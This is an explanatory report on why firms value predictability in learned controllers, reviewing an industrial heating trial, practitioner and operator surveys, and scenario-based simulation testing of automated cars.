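# Predictability as a condition for deploying learned controllers, and the evidence firms accept for it

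## What a learned controller is and what firms mean by predictable

A controller is a device or program, such as a thermostat, cruise control or an autopilot, that keeps a machine or process in a desired state by measuring and adjusting it. For most of the past century, engineers wrote the rule for making these adjustments themselves. With a learned controller, a computer fits the rule to data or finds it by trial and error. Learned controllers steer some cars, tune parts of mobile networks, move robots and run equipment in industrial plants, and in simulation they often outperform controllers with hand-written rules. Firms still tend to restrict what they can do, and will accept somewhat worse performance in return for behaviour they can foresee. Predictability here means how well a firm can say in advance what a system will do, within what limits, and how it will fail.

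### Feedback control in a factory heating network

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes the heating network at the ETA Research Factory, a test plant in Darmstadt. A boiler and two gas engines, which also generate electricity, heat water for the production machines and the building. Sensors at three heights in each storage tank measure the temperature. The setpoint, which is the value the controller should hold, is 70 °C during production and 55 °C when only the building needs heat. The controller compares the sensor readings with the setpoint and adjusts the actuators, which are the parts that physically act on the system, here pumps, valves and burners. The water warms or cools, the sensors report the change, and the cycle repeats in a loop that engineers call feedback.

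Most industrial loops run on a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. It works from the error e, the setpoint minus the measurement, and computes its output u (how far to open a valve, say) as

u = K × (e + (1/Ti) × ∫ e dt + Td × de/dt)

where K, Ti and Td are numbers that an engineer tunes. Take a tank with a setpoint of 70 °C and some invented values. If the proportional term opens the valve 10% for each degree of error, a tank at 66 °C gets a 40% opening. But suppose the tank needs a 20% opening merely to replace the heat it loses. With the proportional term alone the water would settle at 68 °C, where an error of two degrees yields exactly that 20%, and it would stay there. The integral term adds up the error over time and so goes on opening the valve until the gap closes. The derivative term responds to the speed of change. When the water is warming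 fast, it starts to close the valve before the temperature reaches 70 °C.

Hägglund and Guzmán (2024), in *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world*, put PID's share of industrial control solutions at more than 90%. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 66 members of an international committee on industrial control, in which 91% rated PID's practical impact as high and 62% gave the same rating to its best-known rival, model predictive control.

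At each step, a model predictive controller uses a mathematical model of the process to predict the results of different sequences of actions over the coming hours. It picks the cheapest sequence that respects the limits, carries out the first action, and then plans again from new measurements. In the home-heating comparison in *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), the plans reached 3 to 48 hours ahead in steps of 15 to 60 minutes. Model predictive control and PID control are usually used together. According to the engineers' association IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), in petrochemical plants the model predictive controller chooses setpoints and PID loops below it hold them.

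### What changes when the policy is learned

A policy is the rule a learned controller uses to turn what it observes into an action. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible. In the Darmstadt deployment, the policy took in storage temperatures, heat and electricity demand, energy prices and the running state of the machines every three minutes, then chose one of three settings for each of four units, which makes 81 combinations. The reward was lower when operating costs were higher, when water was below its target temperature, and when switching was frequent. Local controllers still handled the pumps and valves, and the plant's old rules served as a fallback controller that took over whenever the buffer tank went outside its permitted temperatures.

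The learned controller was trained in a simulation that the engineers had calibrated against the real plant. Over 90 simulated days, it supplied energy at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the hand-written rules. On the real plant, the learned controller was more expensive, at 8.6 cents compared with 8.3 for the rules. Its shortfall below the target temperature grew from 0.9 degrees in simulation to 3.5 on the real plant, while the rules' shortfall was 1.1 degrees in both. The real trial lasted only three days and the two runs began from different starting conditions, so the small cost difference means little, but the temperature gap is harder to dismiss. The learned controller also ran the plant oddly, repeatedly switching the storage between charging and discharging and never using the second gas engine.

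A learned policy's behaviour is hard to foresee partly because the policy is hard to read. An engineer who knows a PID controller's three tuning numbers can compute its response to any error by hand, whereas a neural network spreads its rule over thousands of numbers or more, none of which means anything by itself. A more basic difficulty is that training fixes a policy's behaviour only in situations like those that came up in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that one training procedure can yield many models with equally good test scores that behave very differently once in use. Its experiments concerned image, language and medical models, not controllers, but a policy is also a function that a computer has fitted, so policies with equally good scores can differ in the same way.

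A benchmark of controllers that decide how many copies of a computer service to run gives a cleaner example. In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026), a policy trained on one randomly varying load had no breaches of its service target on steady, periodic and slowly rising loads. On bursty loads the figure was 13.7, and on sudden surges 19.1. The three easy results would have given an engineer no hint of the two bad ones. A well-tuned fixed rule, which responds only to current processor use, suffered no such loss. (It had no training data to overfit, although whoever tunes a rule also has some load in mind.)

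Conditions in physical plants also drift. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, point to wear in motors and build-up in pipes, which no sensor measures. A plant can therefore move outside the conditions the controller was trained in without any visible change.

Firms respond by stating an operating domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, loads or tasks, in which a system is meant to work. Many researchers also keep the familiar controller and use learning to improve it, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes of process plants. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026) used learning to find good operating parameters and then used them in a plain PID controller. In a simulated industrial process, the hybrid matched the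 best learned controller. If that result holds in a real plant, the trade-off between performance and predictability is smaller than supposed.

### Four meanings of "predictable"

People in industry use "predictable" to describe at least four properties of a system: it does the same thing whenever the situation is the same; it stays within known limits, even if its behavior within them varies; it fails in a known way; or it warns of a likely failure early enough for someone to act. A system can easily have some of these properties without the others.

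A neural network with no random element always gives the same output for the same input, but its output for an untried input may still be unknown. Conversely, a policy that picks valve positions at random behaves differently from run to run, but it will not overheat the tank if a cut-out stops the burners at 85 °C. Shields, which are components that block actions that could breach a safety rule, place limits of this kind on a policy from outside.

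A controller can stay within its limits and still provide poor service. In Darmstadt, the machines need water at 70 °C, but the middle of the buffer tank can fall to 45 °C during production before the old rules take over.

PID control itself has a well-known failure. If the valve is fully open and the water is still too cold, the integral term keeps accumulating error that the valve cannot correct. The water must then overshoot the setpoint before the accumulated sum can fall. FBSwiki's *PID Control*, the online companion to a textbook on feedback, calls this integral windup and gives the standard correction. The basic controller does not signal when windup begins, but engineers expect it and design for it.

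Knowing the conditions under which a system fails can matter more than knowing how often it fails. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads become more winding, another does worse as fog thickens, and two have failure patterns so complex that they are difficult or impossible to predict. The owner of the fog-sensitive car can leave it in the garage on foggy days, in effect excluding fog from its operating domain. The owners of the two cars with complex failure patterns can do very little with the average they know.

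*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts when a learned robot policy will fail. It combines a score for how far the robot's recent observations depart from familiar ones with a score for the uncertainty in the actions the policy generates. Because failures are hard to collect, it helps that the designers calibrated the monitor on a few successful runs and no failures. But the monitor therefore relies on unfamiliarity and uncertainty as proxies for danger, and it could miss a robot that fails confidently in a familiar scene. An alarm also does not limit what happens after it sounds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "predictability" for roughly this ability to recognise likely failure, and they measure consistency, robustness and safety separately.

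None of the four properties makes a system good. A car that leaves the road at every sharp bend is repeatable and fails in a known way, but it is still unsafe. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because a failure can itself be predictable. Rabanser and colleagues would rather have failures that people can expect than rare ones that nobody can foresee. That seems right if the owner can avoid or tolerate the expected failures. If not, the system that fails rarely may well be the better choice.

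### Why a firm would pay for it

Suppose a plant can install one of two controllers (the figures here are invented). Controller A saves 100,000 a year but carries a 1% chance each year of a stoppage that costs 5 million. The expected loss is 50,000 a year, so A nets 50,000 a year on average. Controller B saves only 60,000 a year but carries no such risk. B is therefore worth 10,000 a year more on average, even though A saves more in 99 years out of 100.

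The comparison depends on the 1% figure, because A beats B only if the yearly risk is below 0.8%. If the firm knows only that the risk is between 0.1% and 5%, A's net value could be anywhere from 95,000 to minus 150,000 a year. A trouble-free first year says little about the rate, since even at a 5% risk 19 years in 20 pass without a stoppage. If the firm picks A and the risk is 5%, it ends up on average 210,000 a year worse off than with B. If it picks B and the risk is 0.1%, it gives up 35,000 a year. Not knowing the rate therefore costs the firm money, whether in testing, in reserves against a bad outcome, or in lost savings.

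A's 100,000 is also an estimate, and such estimates usually come from simulations. In Darmstadt, an 18% saving in simulation became a cost increase of about 4% on the real plant. In the home-heating comparison, the purely learned controllers had significantly higher electricity costs than model predictive control, although the latter was given perfect forecasts, which no real house has. Firms that seem cautious about a learned controller are sometimes just guessing correctly that it will not perform as estimated.

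A large firm can average risk over its plants only if their stoppages are independent. If they were, a firm with 100 plants, each with a 1% annual risk, would see about one stoppage a year and would soon learn the rate. But copies of one policy share the same weaknesses. Samad and colleagues contrast a chemical reactor, whose controller engineers tailor and adjust on site, with a car, where tens or hundreds of thousands of vehicles carry the same control program and changing it requires an expensive recall. The carmaker therefore has far more reason to establish the controller's behaviour before the first sale.

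Contracts and liability give firms reasons to want predictability beyond the money lost in stoppages. Contracts often promise a level of service, and a supplier who pays for every breach cares more about the bad hours than the average one. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* ties liability to foreseeable risk and counts a harm as foreseeable if any available diligent method could have predicted it, so under that test a firm would not reduce its liability by choosing not to look for risks.

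Plant staff can switch a PID loop to manual during maintenance or retune it when equipment ages, and Hägglund and Guzmán say that most staff understand how the loop's settings affect its behaviour. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers expected adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves while running, to replace PID. But these controllers proved fragile and gave staff few ways to intervene, and industry rarely uses them today. Lademann and colleagues expect a similar difficulty with learned policies, because even one that performs well may run a plant so differently from the familiar rules that operators are slower to accept it.

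Regulators and certifiers can rule a design out altogether. According to Samad and colleagues, commercial aircraft still fly on PID loops partly because of the burden of certification. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) examines IEC 61508, the basic international standard for safety-related electronic systems. One author works for Siemens Mobility and the other for the certifier TÜV Rheinland. The standard requires a predictable system, and for all but the lowest of its four safety levels it advises against using AI to correct faults. Braband and Schäbe argue that this advice applies only to AI that repairs faults, and that AI could still serve as the controller itself if its behaviour is statistically predictable. An assessor would then count the AI's error rate towards the limit the standard sets on dangerous random failures. This is a weaker requirement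 than identical behaviour every time, but the firm must know the error rate, which the owner of controller A did not.

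## What engineers and buyers say they need

Stoppage costs and liability give firms a reason to prefer a controller whose failures they can foresee, but nobody appears to have asked them directly whether they do prefer one, or whether they would give up performance to get it. Researchers have interviewed engineers about their difficulties, and analysts have polled telecom operators, plant managers and robot developers on what holds automation back, but neither group asked respondents to rank predictability against performance. The answers are only indirect evidence that firms prefer predictability, and they support that claim less consistently than the economic argument would suggest.

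### What engineers told interviewers

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for safety-critical uses. They asked them how they specify training data and runtime monitors, the components that check a model while it is in use. Eight of the interviewees came from five companies, among them a carmaker, a developer of automated driving and a telecom networks company. The other two were academics who had worked in industry.

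Much of the trouble the ten interviewees described was in foreseeing failure. In conventional safety work, an engineer traces how a fault in one component can make the whole system fail. Four interviewees said they could not do this with a learned model because they saw only its inputs and outputs. One of them, who develops and tests automated driving functions, said that after a mistake the team could not tell whether the system had misclassified something, planned badly or carried out the plan badly. Part of the opacity was commercial, since a supplier would not reveal the details. Others could not define the operating domain precisely. They had instructions to collect data "under varying weather conditions" but no way to decide how much of it should show darkness, rain or snow.

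Five interviewees found little help in the safety standards their companies use. One pointed out that ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers acceptable failure rates for hardware but not for software. Braband and Schäbe propose counting an AI's errors as random failures, which would fill a similar gap in the more general standard IEC 61508.

Only one interviewee described anything like a trade-off between predictability and performance. This interviewee said that requiring a second component to confirm what the model detects lowers the share of real objects that the system reports, which improves safety but reduces overall performance. Heyn and colleagues give no figure for the loss or for how much of it a company would accept.

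Engineers in less dangerous fields seem to manage without predicting much about a model's behaviour in advance. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, asked 18 machine-learning engineers open-ended questions about their daily work on applications such as chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance. Many of the engineers release a changed model to a small fraction of users and check the results before releasing it to more. They also write rules by hand to catch bad outputs, and take turns on call to deal with failures. However, the engineers complained of too many alerts, and of filters and checks that pile up over the years and become hard to maintain.

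These engineers deploy models whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, then limit the damage the models can do. That works when a bad output reaches only a few chatbot users, but a plant with one reactor cannot try a new policy on 1% of the reactor. The sample also leans towards success, because every interviewee had been responsible for a model in production and firms that rejected learned models altogether are missing.

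Haj Yahmed, Abbassi and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, examined 357 posts on Stack Overflow, a help forum for programmers, about deploying learned neural-network policies. They sorted the posts into 31 challenges. Problems with the environment, meaning the real or simulated world in which the policy acts, drew the most interest, and communication problems were the hardest to solve. To check the list, they emailed a survey to 218 people, of whom 21 replied, eight of them practitioners.

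The posts are useful for learning what goes wrong in the code, but they are weak evidence of what firms need. A manager who rejected a policy as too unpredictable would have no reason to post on Stack Overflow. Of the 357 posts, 136 concerned web browsers and game engines, where a policy's failure rarely hurts anyone. The data also end in October 2022, before firms began deploying AI agents.

### Ratings of nine qualities

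In *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 practitioners from 15 companies to rate nine qualities of an AI model from 1 to 5. Correctness rated highest, with eleven people giving it a 5 and the other four a 4. Twelve gave a 4 or 5 to robustness (good results on new or noisy data), and eleven did so for efficiency (speed and low cost in use). Ratings of explainability ranged from 1 to 5.

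Practitioners' priorities depended on the application. In search, recommendation and video streaming, they treated speed and cost as fixed limits and accepted less correctness to stay within them. One said that more than 30% of users abandon a search that takes longer than a second. Practitioners whose models run offline, such as those computing scheduled business reports, rated efficiency 1 or 2. Wang and colleagues then surveyed 50 other practitioners, recruited through the paid-survey platform Prolific, who on average rated their agreement with the finding about real-time uses at 4.16 out of 5.

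A limit on response time is a demand for a kind of predictability, since the firm wants answers within a known time. But the practitioners justified the limit by citing users' patience and profit, and did not mention a need to predict behaviour.

Predictability was not among the nine qualities, and all 15 interviewees agreed that the list covered their main concerns. This counts somewhat against the premise that predictability is a condition for deployment. It would count for more if the list separated average accuracy from foreseeable behaviour. Wang and colleagues define correctness as how reliably a model performs its function and produces the expected outputs, so someone who cares about either one could give it a 5. Also, none of the 15 named the control of a physical machine as a specialty. They worked on areas such as fraud detection, advertising and text summaries.

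Some of their working habits fit the premise better than their ratings do. When they needed artificial training data, several used older rule-based methods they could control instead of generative models, whose quality they found unstable. Four retrained their models at fixed intervals or after a fixed amount of new data. One explained that the measures meant to detect changing conditions sometimes missed a change and sometimes detected one that made no difference to the model.

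### Telecom operators

Telecom operators are the best-surveyed buyers, mostly because companies that sell to them pay for the surveys. *AIOps Network Operator Survey* (Brown, 2025) reports answers from 84 people at network operators in July and August 2025. Two suppliers, Amdocs and RADCOM, commissioned the study and helped write the questions. Asked for the biggest obstacle to using AI to monitor network service, 37% of respondents chose the complexity of integrating it with existing systems, and 24% chose an answer that combined accuracy, explainability and trust. Accuracy is a kind of performance and trust may rest on predictability, so we can't tell how many of the 24% were concerned about performance and how many about predictability.

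Amdocs' *Architecting Autonomous Telco Networks* attributes the uneven pace of automation to operators' caution in building trust. Brown's survey gives this some support. In it, 64% of respondents said they either were unlikely to adopt closed-loop automation, in which software acts on its own diagnosis without waiting for a person, or would adopt it only in two to three years. But the same respondents put integration well ahead of trust as an obstacle.

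Other surveys cover predictability even less. Clark (2025), in *Plotting a Course Toward Autonomous Operations*, asked 107 people at telecom companies for their three main challenges in reaching fully autonomous operations. The most common answers were cost, old systems and a shortage of skills, at nearly equal rates. Yigit, Attwood and Gabriel (2026), in *Telco AI Readiness Index*, surveyed 50 of the largest operators between March and May 2026, in partnership with the computer maker Dell. Operators rated their own maturity on eight aspects of adopting AI, and gave lower ratings for tools, skills and coordination between departments. Yigit and colleagues say that more advanced uses, such as closed-loop optimisation, will come later as operators build trust. But none of the eight aspects covered how the AI behaves, so operators could not report concerns about it in their ratings.

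The strongest evidence against treating predictability as a condition for deployment comes from a vendor, Cisco. *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026) previews a survey of 1,396 respondents, 80% of whom are comfortable with high or full autonomy on working networks. Cisco also reports that respondents unanimously required explainability, approval gates, policy limits, ways to override the system, and audit trails that nobody can alter. This is hard to reconcile with the 24% who, according to Cisco, endorse full autonomy with no human oversight, because an approval gate makes the software wait for a human. If respondents do want these conditions, most want a system that acts alone within limits they have set, which is close to what this report means by predictability.

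Operators' reports about themselves also need some discounting. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), executives at the vendor Blue Planet said that operators probably overstate in public how far they have automated. (A vendor with automation to sell has its own reasons for thinking so.)

### Plants and robots

The concerns manufacturers report in surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Deloitte's *AI in manufacturing*, the most common challenge in implementing AI was high cost, at 43%, followed by lack of expertise and resistance to change, both at 35%. When asked about risks, 79% of respondents named disruption to operations. Manufacturers probably worry about both cost and disruption, but neither result shows how much they would spend to reduce the risk of disruption.

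The process industries give similar answers about barriers. Soyka's *Global Autonomous Adoption* describes a survey of 400 energy and chemicals executives and plant managers in 12 countries, commissioned by the equipment maker Schneider Electric. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that, in what appears to be the same survey, 34% named high upfront cost as a barrier and 30% named old systems, while slightly fewer named organisational resistance, cybersecurity and regulation. Resistance could include an operator's well-founded doubt about a controller, or simply a dislike of change. Control Global's *Preparing for AI is a matter of trust* reports that panellists at a 2025 user conference, including speakers from Chevron and ExxonMobil, said scepticism about AI is stronger when the AI is to control a process. That fits this report's premise, but it is the view of a few people at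 a supplier's event.

For robots, the answer also depends on who is asked. *Robotics survey highlights autonomy, digital twins, humanoids and ethics* (Tao, 2025) describes a survey of more than 200 developers and designers by the design firm StudioRed. High cost was named as a barrier to adoption by 73.4% of them, and safety and reliability came second (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). These respondents make robots and were guessing at what stops others from buying them. In Intel's *The Robotics Readiness Gap*, over half of the business leaders said safety concerns had delayed robots in their own organisation, and four in ten said a lack of skills was blocking expansion.

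A fence can make an erratic robot safe, so a safety concern is not always a concern about predictability. In *The Age of the Robot* (2025), a survey by the software maker QNX, 40% of respondents said that "proven reliability and performance" had influenced their trust in robots. That answer combines reliability and performance, the two sides of the supposed trade-off.

### Predictability and explainability

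Predictability differs from explainability, though respondents and researchers often treat them as one thing. Explainability is the ability to show which factors led a model to its decision, and it often helps after the event, when an engineer wants to know why a valve closed. Predictability is how much a firm can say beforehand about what a controller will do. An engineer may be able to explain every failure of a controller without having foreseen any of them, or to set strict limits on a controller whose decisions nobody can explain.

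A traffic signal controller can comply with a rule without being interpretable, although *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) treats compliance and interpretability as a single challenge. The paper reviews research on using reinforcement learning to time traffic signals, which Chen, Fang and Sadeh knew of no city having put into use. One of its examples of compliance is a minimum time for a green light. A simple timer that prevents the light from changing too early guarantees this minimum whatever the neural network computes, so nobody has to understand the network. But the guarantee doesn't help a traffic engineer who has to know which part of the policy to adjust when residents complain that a side street waits too long.

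Brik, Chergui and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI in 6G O-RAN*, state that adoption of AI in mobile networks suffers because operators cannot understand its decisions. They did not measure this, and Brown's later survey gives reason to doubt it. Brown asked operators which methods they use to establish trust in AI decisions. The most common answer was increasing automation gradually under human oversight (58%), followed by simulating a change before making it (55%) and setting clear rules and boundaries (44%). Explainable AI was near the bottom, at 30% or less. The wording of the top three answers also included digital twins, which are simulated copies of a network, so respondents could not choose any of these answers without endorsing digital twins as well. Even so, operators seem to rely more on limits and trials than on explanations. Brown suggests that explanations may be too subjective,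 complex and computationally demanding for now, so the low figure does not necessarily mean that operators don't want them.

Explanation also played a smaller role in a trial of a learned Wi-Fi controller. *From Design to Deployment of Zero-touch Deep Reinforcement Learning WLANs* (2022) describes months of tests in working networks, including one with 30 access points on a campus in Nanjing. According to the paper, explainability lowers the first barrier to adoption, and trust then grows step by step through long experiments. The engineers present a chart as their example of explainability. It compares how busy the radio channels were under the learned controller and under fixed settings, but doesn't give reasons for what the controller did.

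In some industries, explanation matters in its own right. Two of Wang and colleagues' interviewees work on financial fraud, where regulations require a firm to justify freezing a suspicious transaction. A system that gave no reasons would fail that requirement, however predictable it was. Explanation can also make a system more predictable. The engineers who spoke to Heyn and colleagues could have identified more of the ways their models might fail if they had been able to see how the models worked internally.

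### What a measured trade-off would require

Analysts have asked buyers about trade-offs in at least one survey, Heavy Reading's *2024 5G AIOps Operator Survey* (2024), where operators chose between performance and power efficiency. At the edge of the network, 56% put performance first and 44% efficiency, while in the core the split was 51% to 49%. Analysts could easily ask the same kind of question about predictability, but the answers would show only how many operators put it first, not how much performance they would give up for it.

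To measure how much buyers value predictability, a researcher would have to test how much performance they would give up for it. Suppose a plant manager can choose between a controller that saves 8% on energy but has unknown failure conditions and one that saves less but has stated limits. The researcher lowers the second controller's saving until the manager has no preference between the two. If that happens at 5%, predictability is worth three percentage points of energy savings to this manager. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on buyers of learned controllers. Existing studies record the reasons people give, mostly in small samples of those who agreed to talk, and these reasons may not match what the same people buy.

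Firms' actions are in some ways better evidence than their statements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds no confirmed deployment that gives full, unconstrained control to any of several methods that learn a policy from logged data. In one advertising case, engineers used such a method only to tune the parameters of an existing bidding policy, and deployed only those parameters. Their caution is understandable, because an under-trained bidding policy can lose millions within hours. Google similarly narrowed the operating limits of a learned controller that cooled its data centres.

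A restriction on a learned controller doesn't by itself show whether the firm is giving up performance to get predictable behaviour or doubts that the controller would perform as well as promised.

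## Scenario tests for automated cars

A carmaker can learn where its driving system fails by driving for a very long time and counting failures, or by staging the situations it worries about. Counting failures takes too long to be the main method before a first sale. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) states that showing statistically that a car's fatality rate matches that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, and that a software change can mean collecting evidence again. The industry therefore relies heavily on scenarios, which engineers run mostly in simulators. At best, these tests give a firm a list of the conditions under which the car fails, which gives the firm a reason to keep the car out of them.

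Many of the driving systems in these studies use learning only for some tasks, such as recognising objects, and use conventional software for planning and steering. A scenario test evaluates the behaviour of the whole car, not just the learned part.

### From a description in words to one run

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) traces scenario-based testing to PEGASUS, a research project on testing automated cars, which described scenarios at four levels of detail. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the levels. A car cutting in ahead is a good example for illustrating them.

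A functional scenario is a description in ordinary words, such as "a slower car in the left lane moves into the automated car's lane, just in front of it". An abstract scenario puts the same content into a format that a computer can read. A logical scenario names the parameters and gives each a range. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, describe a cut-in with four parameters: the automated car's target speed, the distance at which the other car starts to move over, the time the manoeuvre takes, and the difference in speed. The target speed might range from 20 to 35 metres per second and the distance from 5 to 50 metres (these figures are invented). A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, which a simulator needs before it can run the scenario. For example, the automated car might be travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when the other car, 20 metres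 ahead and 8 metres per second slower, starts a move that takes three seconds.

Engineers then need a measure of how close the run came to a crash. A common one is time to collision, the time until the two cars would touch if both kept their present speed. For the moment the cut-in begins, it is

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed = 20 m ÷ 8 m/s = 2.5 s

The simulator recalculates this throughout the run, and the engineers look at the lowest value. Sorokin and colleagues count a cut-in as a failure if that value is below 0.5 seconds.

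Time to collision can miss dangerous situations. A car following two metres behind another at the same speed is unsafe, but its time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing. Distance measures can also misclassify runs. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a real car against a pedestrian dummy and counted a run as unsafe if the dummy came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre. Because a car is much longer than it is wide, some runs with the dummy beside the car broke this rule even though they were not near-collisions.

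### Why nobody tests every case

Suppose engineers add four more parameters to the cut-in, such as road wetness and sun angle, and try ten values of each of the eight. That makes 10⁸, or 100 million, concrete scenarios. At one second per run, these would take one machine a little over three years, or a thousand machines about 28 hours. But one second is optimistic. Sorokin and colleagues' cut-in tests took about 28 seconds each in a detailed simulator, and at that speed one machine would need about 90 years. A ninth parameter would multiply the time by ten, and the cut-in is only one of many functional scenarios.

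A grid of ten values is also coarse and can miss failures that lie between its points. Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 versions of a scenario in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing, varying only three parameters. About 2% were unsafe, and they found no relation between the parameters and the collisions simple enough for a few hand-picked tests to reveal.

Firms test a sample of scenarios, and nobody has a good rule for when the sample is large enough. Zhao and colleagues point out that the usual measures of coverage record which parts of the parameter space the tests have covered. A firm could reach 100% on such a measure and still not know the probability of a crash.

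### How firms look for critical scenarios

A firm can run only a small share of the possible scenarios, so it tries to pick the ones that matter. For *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2023) interviewed 13 people from seven companies in Sweden about how they do this. Ten of the 13 called a scenario critical if it could expose the car or other road users to harm. Others used wider definitions, with one including any scenario in which a sensor fails to do its job and another including rare scenarios. The companies still picked scenarios mostly by hand.

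Experts usually come up with the first scenarios. At one company, engineers write down the limits of the operating domain and then invent scenarios at its edges. Another example is Sweden's "moose test", a sudden swerve around an obstacle, which became a standard test after cars flipped over in that manoeuvre. Experts quickly produce a useful first set, but the interviewees said coverage soon stops growing and each expert's sense of risk is personal. One interviewee doubted that anyone could list every hazard, even for a narrow operating domain, and gave the example of wheels coming off other vehicles.

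Recorded driving can supply cases that no expert thought of. One team working on automatic emergency braking collected hundreds of thousands of kilometres of driving, searched the recordings for moments when the system would wrongly have braked at full force, and turned the triggers into tests. This is expensive because people have to label the data, and a change of sensors may mean collecting it again. Accident records are also skewed towards human weaknesses. They include crashes that may have little relevance to an automated car, such as those caused by drunk drivers, and omit dangers that human drivers routinely notice and avoid, even if an automated car would drive straight into them.

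The third method is guided search. In Sorokin and colleagues' cut-in experiment, a program starts with 15 concrete scenarios spread across the parameter ranges. It runs each one and scores how close the car came to failing. It then mixes parameter values from the most dangerous scenarios, changes some at random, and runs the new scenarios. It repeats this process for two and a half hours. With the detailed simulator alone, the program ran about 320 tests per search, and the car failed 40% of them.

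Few of the Swedish interviewees used guided search, though all were interested. Their main worry was that it turns up situations that would almost never happen. Another was that many searches leave out sensor quality, so they mostly test how the software acts on what the car has seen, not how well the car sees. One interviewee who works on perception found most of the generated scenarios irrelevant to it. A search can also find the same failure repeatedly. In Sorokin and colleagues' emergency-braking test, one method that used a statistical model to skip some simulations found more than twice as many failures as a search with the detailed simulator alone, but its failures covered only 11% of the distinct groups, compared with 60% for the simulator-only search.

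The interviewees mostly wanted to combine the three methods, but they disagreed about how much weight to give critical scenarios. One said that a firm supplying only the driving software can concentrate on problem cases, whereas the maker of the whole vehicle is liable for everything the vehicle does and must test ordinary driving too. Others saw little point in testing extreme cases early in development, when the system still fails simple ones. Standards were of limited help to them because the design of the car affects which scenarios are critical. A scene that a car with only cameras can't handle may be easy for one that also has radar.

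### What a discovered failure is worth

Finding many failures does not tell a firm how safe the car is, because the tests over-represent danger on purpose. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario, or pfs, in which each scenario counts according to how often it occurs in traffic:

pfs = ∫ I(x) × Op(x) dx

Here x is a concrete scenario, I(x) is 1 if the car fails in it and 0 if not, and Op(x) is the probability density of x in real driving.

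In an invented example, one cut-in in 1,000 leaves a very short gap. The car fails 20% of those and one in 10,000 of the rest, so on the road it fails about three cut-ins in 10,000. If engineers make half their tests short-gap cut-ins, they see a failure rate of about 10%, more than 300 times the rate on the road. Fixing all the short-gap failures would still be worthwhile, because it would remove two thirds of the failures on the road. But if such short gaps occurred only once in 100,000 cut-ins, the same repair would remove only about 2% of road failures, even though the test results would be the same.

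Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each show up, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation. They argue that counting miles has an advantage when many faults are this rare, because driving in normal traffic tends to reveal the common faults first. Scenario tests are better for learning how a car fails, but a firm can use them to work out the failure rate only if it also knows how often each scenario occurs.

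### How well simulation matches the road

If a simulator is easier to drive in than the real world, the car passes tests that it would fail on the road, and the firm gains false confidence. If it is harder, engineers spend their time on failures that do not exist outside the simulator. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of this gap between simulation and reality. Almost all of the studies reported some check on it, but only 61 measured more than one of four things: what the sensors register, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. A more realistic image may not change any test result, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure. The reviewers therefore recommend paired tests, in which researchers run the same scenario in simulation and in reality and report how often the pass-or-fail results differ.

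Fremont and colleagues compared simulations with track tests on a small scale, using a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, an open-source driving system, at a test track in California. From their simulations of a hesitating pedestrian, they chose two unsafe cases, three marginally safe ones and two clearly safe ones, and ran them 23 times in total on the track with a dummy. Of the eight runs of the unsafe cases, five were unsafe on the track (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy after failing to detect it for at least a second. Of the 15 runs of both kinds of safe case, 14 stayed safe (93.3%).

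That is encouraging for using simulation to choose which track tests to run, but it is weak support for trusting a simulated pass. If one in five simulated passes were really unsafe, a batch of 15 would still contain at most one unsafe run about 17% of the time. The single exception was also a bad one, with a closest distance of 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 on the track. Repeats of another case varied from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this came from the equipment rather than the simulator, because staff had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. More runs would have helped, but about eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for some 25 runs.

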